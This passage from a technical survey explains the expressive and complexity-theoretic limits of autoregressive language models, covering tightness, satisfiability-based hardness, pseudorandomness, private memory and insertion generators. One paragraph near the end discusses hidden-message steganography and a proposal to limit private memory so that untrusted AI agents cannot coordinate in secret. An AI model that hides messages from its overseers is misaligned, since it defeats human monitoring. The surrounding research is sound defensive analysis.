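With real-valued outputs, Yang and colleagues show that this equivalence fails. In their example, the letter a can lead to either of two states, each of which loops back to itself on a further a, one with weight ½ and the other with weight ¾. Suppose that the first a leads to each state with probability ½, and that the automaton stops whenever it does not loop. After n letters, the probability of writing another is

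((½)ⁿ + (¾)ⁿ) / ((½)ⁿ⁻¹ + (¾)ⁿ⁻¹).

This probability is 0.625 after one letter, 0.650 after two, 0.673 after three and 0.746 after eleven. The longer the string, the more likely it is that the automaton is in the state with the ¾ loop, so the probability keeps rising towards ¾ without reaching it. A deterministic automaton would need a separate state for each of these values. The prediction depends on how probable each state is, not just on which states are possible, and the ratio of the two probabilities changes with every letter.

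A transformer with rightmost-hard attention and no position encodings therefore cannot define this distribution, even though the strings it produces are exactly the non-empty strings of a's. Yang and colleagues note that the field still lacks good general techniques for proving that a generator cannot express a given real-valued distribution.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) goes in the opposite direction and approximates a one-layer softmax transformer by a weighted automaton. The method tabulates the transformer's output for every pair of a beginning and a continuation up to a fixed length. Compressing this table to rank r gives an automaton with r states. An exact automaton exists only if the full, infinite table has finite rank. The table also grows quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has about 2.5 billion rows even when beginnings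 are at most two tokens long.

### A small loss that hides a complete failure

Hahn's theorem about softmax transformers and PARITY uses cross-entropy to measure how far a transformer's distribution is from that of a probabilistic automaton that can stop only after an even number of 1s. The cross-entropy is computed from the transformer's next-symbol predictions on strings the automaton generates.

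Suppose this automaton stops with probability 0.1 after an even number of 1s and otherwise writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the first symbol, an unfinished string is equally likely to have an even or an odd number of 1s. The best predictions based on this parity have an average cross-entropy of about 1.18 bits per symbol. Without any information about the earlier symbols, the best prediction gives EOS a probability of 0.05 every time, and the cross-entropy is about 1.24 bits. By Hahn's theorem, the cross-entropy of a softmax transformer with bounded scores and Lipschitz layers approaches this higher value as strings grow longer.

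The difference is only about 0.05 bits per symbol, but it greatly changes which strings the model generates. The automaton never stops after an odd number of 1s, whereas a transformer that gives EOS a probability of 0.05 after every long string ends about half of its long strings that way. Svete and Cotterell worry that describing a model by a set of strings leaves out the probabilities. An average over probabilities also leaves out information, since it can be close to correct even when the model completely fails to exclude strings outside the set.

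The theorem does not cover transformers that use layer normalisation without the small constant ε. Chiang and Cholak showed that adding one more layer to any such recogniser can bring its cross-entropy as close to zero as desired. Their result concerns recognition, not next-symbol prediction.

### When generation fails to end

In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) call a generator tight if it stops with probability 1. The coin from the first section that can show heads for ever is not tight. Du and colleagues also describe a bigram model that is not tight. Once it has written b, it can only write b again, and it has probability ⅔ of never stopping.

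A finite-state generator is tight if and only if it can reach an ending from every state it can enter. An n-gram model estimated from corpus counts always meets this condition, because every history in the corpus comes from a text that ends.

A generator with infinitely many states can have a positive chance of stopping at every step and still run forever. Du and colleagues describe a recurrent network that, after producing t symbols, has a 1/(eᵗ + 1) chance of stopping. These probabilities (0.5, 0.27, 0.12, 0.05, ...) fall so fast that the network has only a 70% chance of ever stopping. If they are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on instead, the chance of getting past the first N steps is 1/(N + 1), which goes to zero as N grows. That generator is tight, although the average length of its strings is infinite.

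A generator is tight exactly if its probability of stopping at step t, given that it has not stopped before, equals 1 for some t or sums to infinity over all t. Cotterell and colleagues also state this general condition in their textbook.

Du and colleagues prove that softmax transformers of fixed depth meet the condition. If the input vectors lie in a bounded region, the vectors in every layer stay within a fixed bounded region at all lengths, because attention only averages vectors and the other operations are continuous. The final scores are therefore bounded, so the probability of EOS is at least some constant c > 0 at every step. The chance of continuing for n steps is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

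This guarantee may be weak in practice, because with 50,000 tokens and scores between −10 and 10, the bound on c is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The argument also requires bounded position encodings. If the encoding contained the position number itself, a transformer could copy it into the score of a symbol and reproduce the recurrent network that may never stop.

The same argument limits which distributions these transformers can define. Because the chance of stopping never falls below c, the chance of getting past N steps shrinks at least exponentially as N grows. A softmax transformer with bounded vectors therefore cannot define a distribution in which that chance is 1/(N + 1), even though such a distribution is tight.

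Decoding rules can make a tight model non-tight by removing EOS from the distribution. Du and colleagues mention nucleus sampling as a case where infinite texts must be considered. In the imperfect model of (ab)\* above, EOS has a probability of 0.39 after every b, so ordinary sampling soon stops. Greedy decoding always picks a at that point, so it never stops.

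## Languages that are easy to check but hard to generate left to right

The limits in the previous sections come from the transformer's structure, such as its fixed number of layers. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) found a broader limit in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. It applies to every generator that computes its next-symbol probabilities in polynomial time, including recurrent networks and transformers of any practical depth. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, some languages have fast recognisers, but no such generator produces exactly their strings.

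### A formula followed by a solution

Each string in their example language consists of a logical formula, encoded in 0s and 1s, followed by truth values for its variables that make the formula true. One of their formulas is

(A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ ∨ A₃) ∧ (A₁ ∨ ¬A₄).

The assignment 1101 makes A₁, A₂ and A₄ true and A₃ false. Both brackets are then true, so the formula followed by 1101 is in the language. A recogniser can check any such string quickly by substituting the values into the formula.

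A generator has to write the first value before there is an assignment to check. Lin and colleagues give each string of length n in the language a weight of (⅓)ⁿ⁺¹ and all other strings a weight of zero, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. All assignments for a given formula have the same length, so every satisfying assignment is equally probable once the formula has been written. The probability that the first value is 1 is therefore the fraction of satisfying assignments that begin with 1.

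If A₁ is true, both brackets are true and all 8 settings of the other variables work. If A₁ is false, A₄ must be false too, and A₂ cannot be true while A₃ is false, which leaves 3 solutions. In total 11 of the 16 assignments satisfy the formula, so the correct probability of writing 1 first is 8/11. The later steps require the same kind of count:

| Values so far | Solutions that continue with 1 | Solutions that continue with 0 | Pr(1) |
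|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 3 | 8/11 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Counting a formula's solutions is easy with four variables, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ assignments, and no known method counts the solutions of every formula in polynomial time.

A generator can easily produce some of this language without errors by writing only formulas that are true when all variables are true and following each with a row of 1s. It is hard to build a generator that can produce every string in the language and no others.

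### Deciding satisfiability from one probability

A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would lead to one for every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

Lin and colleagues show that a generator for their language would provide such a method. Given a formula φ, they add a new variable in front of the others and build a formula φ′ that is true exactly when all variables are false, or when the new variable is true and the others satisfy φ. This ensures that φ′ always has a solution. If φ has none, no string in the language begins with φ, so the next-symbol probability after it is undefined.

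The all-false assignment always satisfies φ′. Every other solution consists of a 1 followed by a solution of φ. If φ has N solutions, the probability of writing 1 after φ′ is therefore

Pr(1 | φ′) = N / (N + 1).

This probability is 11/12 for the formula above and 0 for A₁ ∧ ¬A₁, which has no solution. A generator that correctly identified only which probabilities are zero could therefore decide satisfiability, and one that gave exact probabilities could also count solutions.

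### What polynomially many parameters rule out

A trained network's weights may store the results of a very long computation, so its running time alone does not measure what it can do. Lin and colleagues allow for this by letting the generator have different weights for each string length n. The weights may come from any method, including training with unlimited data and computation, as long as their size and the time needed to use them grow at most polynomially with n.

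The languages that a recogniser can decide under these conditions form the class P/poly. This class includes some languages that no single program can decide, because the weights for each length can encode information that no program could compute. The theorems assume that NP is not contained in P/poly.

The limit on size prevents the network from storing all the answers. A tree that stores the next-symbol probabilities after every bit string of up to 50 symbols has about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, but a network with n³ parameters has only 125,000 when n = 50. Such a network can store some answers but must compute the rest. If the assumption holds, models whose size grows polynomially with string length must fail at some lengths, however they are trained.

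The assumption implies that P differs from NP, but the converse is not known. Karp and Lipton gave evidence for the assumption in 1980 by showing that if NP were contained in P/poly, an infinite hierarchy of complexity classes above NP would collapse to its second level. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P differs from NP at 96%, after AI systems had proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

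Another AI proof, in October 2026, bears more directly on the example language. It refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability takes exponential time even if each bracket of the formula contains at most three parts. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm can also count the solutions. It can therefore compute the exact next-symbol probability for such formulas in subexponential time. This is still more than polynomial time, so the theorems of Lin and colleagues hold. The algorithm also has no practical effect on generators, because it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

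### Exact probabilities, support, ranking and approximation

Lin and colleagues prove four theorems about generators with polynomial running time and polynomially many parameters. Theorem 1 shows that no such generator defines exactly the distribution described above, although a simple program can compute the weight of any given string.

Theorem 2 extends this result by showing that no such generator can have the language as its support, the set of strings with positive probability, whatever those probabilities are. Two distributions with the same support agree on which next symbols have probability zero, so one could still use a generator with the right support to determine whether φ is satisfiable. A softmax generator cannot have the right support for a simpler reason, since it never gives a symbol probability zero.

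By Theorem 3, if such a generator gives positive probability to every string in the language, it also gives some string outside the language at least as high a probability as one inside it. For example, suppose it gives an invalid string probability 2⁻⁵⁰. A formula with 51 variables that every assignment satisfies has 2⁵¹ valid continuations. The resulting strings have a total probability of at most 1, so at least one of them has probability 2⁻⁵¹ or less. There is such a pair in which the valid string's length is at most polynomial in the invalid string's length.

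This theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it does not show that a generator would rank a wrong assignment above a right one *for the same formula*, which is what matters when a program uses a model to choose between answers. The two strings it compares can contain different formulas, and the valid one ranks low because the probability is spread over many strings. For softmax generators, the argument does not need the assumption about NP.

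Theorem 4 shows that no such generator can estimate all the nonzero next-symbol probabilities to within a constant factor, even if it uses randomness and may be wrong up to a third of the time. To prove this for a factor of 10, one can add seven variables to φ′ that must be false in the all-false solution but can take any value in the others. If φ is satisfiable, at least 128 solutions now begin with 1 and only one begins with 0, so the probability of 0 is at most 1/129. If φ is not satisfiable, the probability of 0 is 1. An estimate within a factor of 10 is at most 0.078 in the first case and at least 0.1 in the second, so it distinguishes them. The same proof works for larger factors if more variables are added.

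The theorem also holds for a variant of the distribution in which every string has positive probability. So, unlike in Theorem 2, softmax generators fail here for a reason other than their inability to assign zero probability.

### What other kinds of model give up

Lin and colleagues compare autoregressive models with three alternatives. In the table, "fast" means in polynomial time.

| Model family | Polynomially many parameters | Fast scoring of a finished string | Fast sampling | Possible supports |
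|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | yes | yes | yes | some languages in P, but not all |
| Energy-based | yes | yes | no | all languages in P, but no NP-complete ones |
| Latent-variable | yes | no | yes | all languages in NP |
| Lookup | no | yes | yes | any language |

An energy-based model gives each finished string a non-negative weight, and the weights do not have to add up to 1. This makes it similar to a recogniser, and any fast recogniser can serve as an energy-based model by giving valid strings a positive weight and all others zero.

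For the example language, Lin and colleagues construct a small recurrent network that computes a string's weight when each bracket has three parts. The network has one unit for every possible bracket, so the number of units grows with the cube of the number of variables. As it reads the formula, it switches on the unit for each bracket that occurs. As it reads the assignment, it switches off the units for the brackets that each value makes true. If any unit is still on at the end, the weight is zero. A simple network can therefore score strings from a distribution that no autoregressive model of polynomial size and running time can match. However, sampling from an energy-based model may require adding up the weights of exponentially many strings.

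A lookup model avoids that computation by storing the answers, but the storage can grow exponentially with string length. Some practical systems use a milder version, in which a neural network searches a copy of its training text. That copy grows only in proportion to the training data, so it cannot hold every possible beginning of a string. Latent-variable models avoid the large storage by generating hidden symbols along with the visible ones, but they can't score strings quickly.

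Lin and colleagues also tested whether scoring whole strings helps with ordinary text. In pilot experiments, purely energy-based models predicted held-out text worse than comparable autoregressive ones. A hybrid that multiplied an autoregressive model's probability by a learned correction for the whole string did slightly but significantly better than the autoregressive model alone, with both network types and all three datasets they tried. This doesn't show that ordinary text contains anything as hard as satisfiability, because the correction may just have made up for imperfect training of the autoregressive model.

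### Imposing a rule on an existing generator

The same difficulty arises when a language model must follow a rule about the whole text, such as "contain this word" or "have exactly twelve syllables". The ideal result is the model's own distribution restricted to texts that obey the rule, so if one permitted text was 100 times as probable as another, it should still be 100 times as probable.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, proved that restricting a model to outputs that satisfy a rule can produce a distribution that no polynomial-time generator can match, even if both the model and the rule are easy to compute. In their example, the model can generate any Boolean formula followed by any assignment, and the rule is that the assignment must satisfy the formula. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time generator has the same set of possible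 outputs as the restricted distribution, let alone the same probabilities. This assumption is weaker than that of Lin and colleagues, and it is enough because the proof considers one fixed generator for all lengths rather than separate weights for each length.

In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) proved hardness even for rules that only fix the length of the text. Their model writes a random bit for each variable of a formula. If the bits satisfy the formula, the model stops. Otherwise it writes one of two extra symbols, chosen with equal probability, and then stops. Every step is easy to compute because the model only has to check a completed assignment.

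With the four-variable formula above, the model writes exactly four symbols with probability 11/16. In general, the probability of stopping without an extra symbol is the number of solutions divided by the number of assignments. Computing it is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. To sample exactly from the model's four-symbol outputs, a generator would have to write 1 first with probability 8/11, although the original model does so with probability ½. A finite automaton can check the length, so the difficulty comes from combining the rule with the model.

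The same construction shows that finding a model's most probable text is NP-hard. In this example, each satisfying assignment is a single text with probability 1/16, while the 1/16 for each non-satisfying assignment is split between two texts. So if the formula has a solution, the most probable text is a satisfying assignment.

For an n-gram model, restricting the length is easy. Its predictions depend only on a fixed number of recent symbols, so one can combine it with the rule's automaton and work backwards from the end, calculating the probability of completing a permitted text from each combined state. A neural generator's next-symbol probabilities may depend on the entire text so far, in which case no fixed number of states is enough. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text ends in "love". With a vocabulary of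 50,000 tokens and a length of ten, a direct calculation would have to add up the probabilities of about 2 × 10⁴² texts.

A neural model can easily generate text with a given beginning, because it only has to continue from there. Generating text with a given ending, or filling a gap between a given beginning and ending, is hard in general. Pachet and Roy suggest that this explains why language models often miss a required metre by one syllable. But such errors are weak evidence for this explanation, since a model may just miscount syllables. The theorem also does not show that twelve-syllable lines are a hard case for any actual language model.

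### Why masking illegal symbols changes the probabilities

A common way to impose a rule is to mask forbidden next symbols, setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. However, the generator can still reach a dead end. With the formula (A₁ ∨ A₂) ∧ (A₁ ∨ ¬A₂), writing 0 for A₁ doesn't make either bracket false yet, but no value of A₂ can then make both true. Avoiding all dead ends requires answering the prefix question, which for this language means deciding satisfiability.

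Even a mask that never allows a dead end distorts the distribution. Suppose a model writes four random bits after the original four-variable formula, and a perfect mask forbids a bit only if no solution continues with it. Both 0 and 1 are allowed at first, so each keeps its probability of ½. The final probabilities are:

| Assignments | Correct probability of each | Probability of each after masking |
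|---|---|---|
| the eight that begin with 1 | 1/11 | 1/16 |
| 0000 and 0010 | 1/11 | 1/8 |
| 0110 | 1/11 | 1/4 |

The mask depends on whether a prefix has any solutions, but not on how many it has, so solutions that begin with 0 are too probable. For simple rules, finite automata make it easy to check whether a prefix has a solution. This prevents dead ends but doesn't correct the probabilities.

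Kim and colleagues give the example of forbidding the word "malaria". In the ideal distribution, sentences about mosquitoes raising the risk of something become less probable from the start, because many of them would have ended in the forbidden word. A mask blocks the word only when the model is about to write it, so the model writes these beginnings as often as before and then has to complete them another way.

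Requiring a word can distort the text even more. Suppose that at each step a model writes "good" with probability 0.01, stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes another word. If a mask prevents the model from stopping before it has written "good", the word first appears after 90 steps on average. Without the mask, in the texts that contain "good", it first appears after about 9 steps on average, because most texts that go long without the word end before reaching it. Kim and colleagues predicted that this kind of masking would make texts too long, and an experiment confirmed it.

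Rejection sampling gives exactly the ideal distribution by generating complete texts with the original model until one satisfies the rule. This takes 16/11 attempts on average for the four-variable formula, but about a trillion for a formula with 40 variables and one solution.

Kim and colleagues therefore train a second generator to approximate the ideal distribution and use rejection sampling on its output. They prove that

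KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) + log(1/r),

where g is the ideal distribution, a′ the second generator, g′ its output after rejection and r the share of texts accepted. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The first term on the right is the remaining distortion, and the second reflects the cost of rejected attempts.

For the four-variable formula, the total is 0.54 bits with the original model as a′, all from rejected attempts. With the masked model, it is 0.18 bits, all from distortion, because every text is accepted. A better approximation lowers the upper limit on both terms. Training alone cannot guarantee that a softmax model obeys the rule, so the final check is still necessary.

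### Hard cases, average losses and extra computation

The worst-case hardness results of Lin and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Pachet and Roy show that a generator must fail on some formulas, but those formulas could be rare. Lin and colleagues leave open whether *most* languages in P are beyond autoregressive models, and relate this to unsolved questions about how hard NP-complete problems are on average.

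Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that, if one-way functions exist, there are distributions that a fast program can sample from but that every polynomial-time next-symbol model predicts poorly on average. The model's cross-entropy exceeds the minimum by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Most cryptographers believe they exist, which would imply that P differs from NP.

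Pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do, can produce text that is easy to check but hard to generate left to right. Suppose a program expands 100 random bits into 1,000 bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses, and then writes out the original 100. A recogniser can check the text by running the program on the last 100 bits and comparing the output with the first 1,000. The text contains only 100 bits of randomness, but no fast next-symbol model can predict the first 1,000 bits much better than chance, so its loss is at least about 900 bits above the minimum. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses a similar example, in which the product of two large primes comes before its factors. Both distributions are artificial, and neither shows that ordinary text has this property.

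The theorems of Lin and colleagues also cover models that do extra computation before each visible symbol, as long as the total work stays polynomial. Given a formula as a prompt, such a model cannot reliably find a solution for every satisfiable formula, even if it writes a long chain of thought first. Lin and colleagues note that generators can escape this limit if they spend more than polynomial time on a symbol. With exponential time, for example, a model could try every assignment. Extra steps within polynomial time can still help, because many problems in P may be too hard for a single pass.

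## How the order of writing and hidden information affect generation

A left-to-right generator has to compute each symbol from the symbols already written. An ordinary random program, or sampler, can instead draw random bits at the start, keep them private, and compute the parts of the text from them in any order. A sampler can therefore produce some texts much more easily than a left-to-right generator.

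### Producing a parity bit without computing parity

Take n random bits r₁ to rₙ, and output r₁, then r₁ + r₂, r₂ + r₃ and so on up to rₙ₋₁ + rₙ, and finally rₙ, with all sums modulo 2. Viola (2010), in *The complexity of distributions*, credits this construction to Babai and to Boppana and Lagarias. If the random bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the output is 11101:

| Output position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
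| Rule | r₁ | r₁ + r₂ | r₂ + r₃ | r₃ + r₄ | r₄ |
| Value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each random bit appears in exactly two output bits, so the output string always has an even number of 1s, and its last bit is the parity of the others. The first n output bits determine the random bits, since rᵢ is the sum of the first i output bits. Every string of length n + 1 in PARITY is therefore equally likely. Each output bit depends on at most two random bits, even though AC0 circuits cannot compute the parity of n bits.

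A left-to-right generator for the same distribution can choose each of the first n bits uniformly at random, but must then compute their parity. A network with unique-hard attention cannot compute it in a single pass once n is large enough. Writing the visible bits in a different order does not help, because whichever bit comes last is the parity of the rest. The network can generate the distribution if it is allowed to write extra symbols that a program later deletes. It could alternate between a random bit rᵢ, which is later deleted, and the visible bit rᵢ₋₁ + rᵢ. The deleted bits would then be the running parities of the visible ones, and the network would need only the last three symbols at any step.

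Viola notes that AC0 circuits can also generate a random string together with its majority bit, up to an exponentially small error, although they cannot compute majority. But sampling is not always easier than computing. Viola proved that if each output bit depends on at most a small multiple of log n random bits, and the total number of random bits is close to the minimum, the output distribution is far from uniform over the strings of length n with exactly half 1s. A left-to-right generator that can count can sample this uniform distribution by writing 1 at each step with probability equal to the number of 1s still needed divided by the number of symbols left.

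### A number before its factors

Any generator that can use polynomial time on each symbol can compute parity, so private bits matter in that example only for shallow networks. Other texts are hard for all fast left-to-right generators to produce, such as a number followed by its prime factors. Gabriel Wu described this example in 2023, and *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) cites it.

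A sampler can choose two random primes, say 53 and 61, keep them in memory and write "3233, 53, 61". A left-to-right generator can easily write "53, 61, 3233", because it can reread the factors and multiply them. If the product must come first, the generator could choose the primes before writing the first digit, but it cannot store them, so by the time it reaches the factors it has only the product to work from. A fast generator with the right distribution would therefore quickly factor any product of two such primes, because given the product as the beginning of a text, it would continue with the factors.

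The same argument applies to any one-way function f when f(x) is written before a random x, even if the generator is only approximately correct. Arnon and colleagues show that if the generator's distribution is within d bits of the correct one, measured by KL divergence, its continuations invert f with probability at least 2⁻ᵈ. An error of 10 bits would still give a success rate of at least 1 in 1,024. For an x of n bits, every generator of polynomial size must therefore have an error above log₂ n bits once n is large enough.

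This limit is broader in one respect than the limit for the satisfiability language in the previous section. The theorems of Lin and colleagues apply to generators that compute the probability of each next symbol. This limit also covers generators that choose the symbol by any fast random procedure, even one that doesn't compute its probability.

### Cumulative probabilities

*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) shows that a distribution's next-symbol probabilities are computable in polynomial time exactly when its cumulative probabilities are. The cumulative probability of a string is the total probability of all strings up to and including it in alphabetical order.

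The three-bit strings with an even number of 1s show why the two are equivalent. In order, they are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability ¼. Strings with the same beginning are always next to each other in the order, so subtracting one cumulative probability from another gives their total probability. The last string that begins with 0 is 011, and its cumulative probability is ½, so the strings that begin with 0 have a total probability of ½. Subtracting the cumulative probability of 000 gives ½ − ¼ = ¼ for those that begin with 01. After 0, the probability of 1 is therefore ¼ ÷ ½ = ½.

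In the other direction, a string comes before 101 if it begins with 0, which has probability ½, or with 100, which has probability 0. Adding ¼ for 101 itself gives a cumulative probability of ¾. Longer strings add only a few terms per position, so a generator's next-symbol probabilities are enough to compute the sum quickly.

If one-way functions exist and f is one, the text made of f(x) followed by x is easy to sample, but its cumulative probabilities cannot be computed efficiently. Computational Complexity's *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) points out that a chatbot has to continue text supplied by the user, which requires more than the ability to sample complete texts. Computable cumulative probabilities make this possible.

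### Compression that preserves alphabetical order

A good next-symbol model can also compress text by giving short codes to probable strings. Mazor and colleagues prove that such models are equivalent to codes that preserve alphabetical order.

The earlier generator for (ab)\* gives the empty string probability ½, ab probability ¼ and abab probability ⅛. A method called arithmetic coding places these strings side by side on the interval from 0 to 1, in alphabetical order, with widths equal to their probabilities. It then gives each string a binary code that identifies its part of the interval:

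| String | Part of the interval | Code |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 to ½ | 0 |
| ab | ½ to ¾ | 10 |
| abab | ¾ to ⅞ | 110 |

The length of each code in bits is exactly the negative base-2 logarithm of the string's probability. With other probabilities, a code can be up to 2 bits longer than this. So if a model's cross-entropy is δ bits above the minimum, its codes are on average at most δ + 2 bits longer than the minimum.

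Decoding random bits turns a code into a model. A random sequence begins with 10, and so produces ab, with probability ¼. In general, a string with a code of ℓ bits appears with probability at least 2⁻ˡ. Because the code preserves order, the random sequences that decode to strings up to a given point also form one block, and a binary search can find where it ends. The block's size gives the cumulative probability, from which the next-symbol probabilities follow. The model is no further above the minimum than the code was.

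If one-way functions exist, the equivalence fails without the requirement about order. The previous section's example was a text of 1,000 pseudorandom bits followed by their 100-bit seed. An ordinary compressor can keep only the seed and recompute the rest. An order-preserving code needs about 1,000 bits or more, because a shorter one would yield a model that predicts the pseudorandom part. Mazor and colleagues suggest that this explains why researchers have built good compressors from language models but only poor language models from compressors. They also acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, that the best language models use far more computation than the best ordinary compressors.

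### When a text looks more random than it is

Arnon and colleagues study "sequential samplers", left-to-right generators that draw each symbol with a randomised circuit of polynomial size. The circuit can reread everything written so far, can have any depth, and can be found by any method. Work by Vadhan and Zheng in 2012 and by Agrawal and co-authors in 2019 already contained a criterion for which distributions such generators can produce, and Arnon and colleagues make it precise.

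The criterion compares two measures of uncertainty about the next symbol, entropy and pseudoentropy. Entropy measures how uncertain the symbol is, given the text before it. Pseudoentropy measures how uncertain it can appear to a polynomial-size circuit, and is defined as the largest entropy of any substitute symbol that no such circuit can distinguish from the real one, given the same preceding text. The pseudoentropy gap is the sum, over all positions, of pseudoentropy minus entropy. A fast left-to-right generator with a small error exists if and only if this gap is small.

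For the same pseudorandom text, the gap is at least about 900 bits, which matches the excess loss in the previous section. For f(x) followed by x, the gap is at least ½ log₂ n bits for large n. The gap depends only on the distribution, so no amount of training data can remove it. But proving that a distribution has a large gap usually requires a cryptographic assumption, so the criterion alone does not settle hard cases.

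Fortnow shows that if a next-symbol model with efficiently computable probabilities fits pseudorandom text at least as well as fair coin tossing does, the model's own distribution must be almost identical to coin tossing. The proof uses the logarithm of the ratio between the probability coin tossing gives a string and the probability the model gives it. On pseudorandom strings, this quantity is at most zero on average, because the model fits them at least as well. If the average were noticeably higher on truly random strings, one could use the model to tell the two kinds of string apart, which would contradict pseudorandomness. The average on random strings is the KL divergence between coin tossing and the model, so this divergence must be close to zero.

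### The cost of removing private memory

A generator could avoid these problems if it could carry private information from one step to the next. The parity sampler needs only one private bit, the latest rᵢ. A generator of pseudorandom text could keep its seed. The vectors that a transformer stores while it generates text do not count as private information, because it could recompute them from the visible text.

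Arnon and colleagues prove that a generator without private memory can imitate one that has k bits of it, but their method multiplies the size of the circuits by about 2ᵏ. The imitation has to guess a private state that fits the text so far. It does this one symbol at a time, because rerunning the original generator until it produced the same text could take exponentially long. The method runs the first step many times and keeps the private states from the runs that produced the actual first symbol. It then draws starting states from this collection, does the same for the second symbol, and so on. It also adds one to the count of every possible state, so that none has probability zero.

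For a text of n symbols and a total error of at most δ bits, the number of runs at each position is

m = 4n² × (size of the alphabet) × 2ᵏ / δ.

With 100 binary symbols and δ = 1, one private bit requires 160,000 runs, ten require about 82 million, and forty require about 9 × 10¹⁶. If the number of private bits, k, grows only in proportion to log n, the number of runs stays polynomial. A few private bits therefore add nothing to what polynomial-size generators can do, even though a single one lets a shallow network handle parity.

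It is not known whether every method needs computation that scales as 2ᵏ. Arnon and colleagues show that a method that learns about the private states only through independent samples needs at least ⅜ × 2ᵏ samples to estimate their distribution with an average error of at most ¼ bit. A circuit that used the generator's inner workings might do better, though for a pseudorandom generator with a k-bit seed, searching through the seeds seems to be the only option.

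In public-key steganography, a sender hides a message in ordinary-looking text using only a key that anyone may know. Arnon and colleagues prove that generators with private memory proportional to log n cannot reproduce such a scheme's texts for two different messages with negligible error. They suggest that limiting private memory could therefore help prevent untrusted AI agents from coordinating in secret. The theorem does not cover agents that already share a secret or can run outside programs, and it does not rule out a cruder scheme whose error is small but not negligible.

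### Inserting symbols anywhere

A generator can choose where to write instead of keeping private information. The Insertion Transformer, which Stern and co-authors introduced in 2019, can insert a symbol at any point in the text. In the factoring example, it can write 53 and 61 first and then insert 3233 in front of them. It can likewise write a random x and then insert f(x) in front of it, which exactly reproduces a distribution that no fast left-to-right generator closely approximates.

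Writing from right to left would also solve that example, but no fixed order works for pseudorandom text, which looks random in every order. Arnon and colleagues nevertheless construct a pseudorandom generator whose output can be written by insertion, without private memory. For a number t, the construction has three stages:

1. Write t² random bits, in t groups of t. The parity of each group supplies one bit of a seed.
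2. Recompute the seed from these bits at every step, and append the 2t² pseudorandom bits that it produces.
3. Next to each of the original t² bits, insert a new random bit, before or after it with equal probability.

The visible text serves as temporary memory, and the third stage then hides the seed. If a pair reads 01 or 10, nobody can tell which of the two bits was there first. So a group's parity remains completely uncertain unless the two bits match in every one of its t pairs, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵗ. With t = 40, the chance that this happens in at least one of the 40 groups is at most about 1 in 27 billion.

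Insertion still cannot replace private memory completely. Assuming that some functions are extremely hard to invert, Arnon and colleagues construct a distribution that is easy to sample but that no fast insertion generator without private memory can approximate well. Each text has 2t symbols, which together reveal x, but any t of them reveal only f(x). If a good generator existed, someone who knew only f(x) could make up t symbols, let the generator insert the rest, and read off an input that f maps to the same value. That would invert f, which is assumed to be hard. The alphabet in this construction grows exponentially with t, and it is not known whether the result holds for small alphabets.

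These theorems compare what circuits can do under different rules for writing. They are a reason to study insertion models, but they do not show that a trained insertion model writes better text.

### Hidden text before the visible text

A generator can also write its hidden information as ordinary symbols and omit them from the final text. Lin and colleagues prove that this greatly enlarges the set of possible supports, even if the hidden text is at most polynomially longer than the visible text.

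Their first example reverses the order of the satisfiability language. The generator writes the values of the variables first, then a formula that those values make true. For four variables, it might write 11110, which gives their number, followed by the values 1101. It then builds the formula out of bracketed parts, choosing variables at random, and does not close a bracket until something in it is true. It also continues until every variable has appeared. With 1101, it could write

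(A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ ∨ A₃) ∧ (A₁ ∨ ¬A₄).

Every step is easy. Deleting the first nine symbols leaves only the formula. The visible texts are exactly the satisfiable formulas of this form, and recognising them is NP-complete. If NP is not contained in P/poly, no fast recogniser of polynomial size can decide which texts this generator can produce.

Lin and colleagues extend the result to every non-empty language in NP by allowing separate weights for each length. The generator first writes a random candidate string, then a random attempt at a proof that the candidate belongs to the language. If the proof is valid, the generator may copy the candidate into the visible text. Otherwise it writes an example from the language that is stored in its weights. The visible text is therefore always a valid string, and every valid string has some chance of appearing. The stored examples appear far too often, so the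 theorem shows which strings can be generated but does not show that their probabilities are sensible.

The latent-variable models of the previous section are generators of this kind. They cannot quickly compute the probability of a visible text, because that probability is a sum over all the hidden texts that could have come before it.

Hidden text that comes after the visible text gives a generator no extra power. If a generator writes a visible text, then a marker, then hidden symbols, it chooses every visible symbol before any hidden one exists. An ordinary generator can use the same next-symbol probabilities and stop where the first one would have written the marker. It then produces the same visible texts with the same probabilities, so the limits on ordinary generators still apply.

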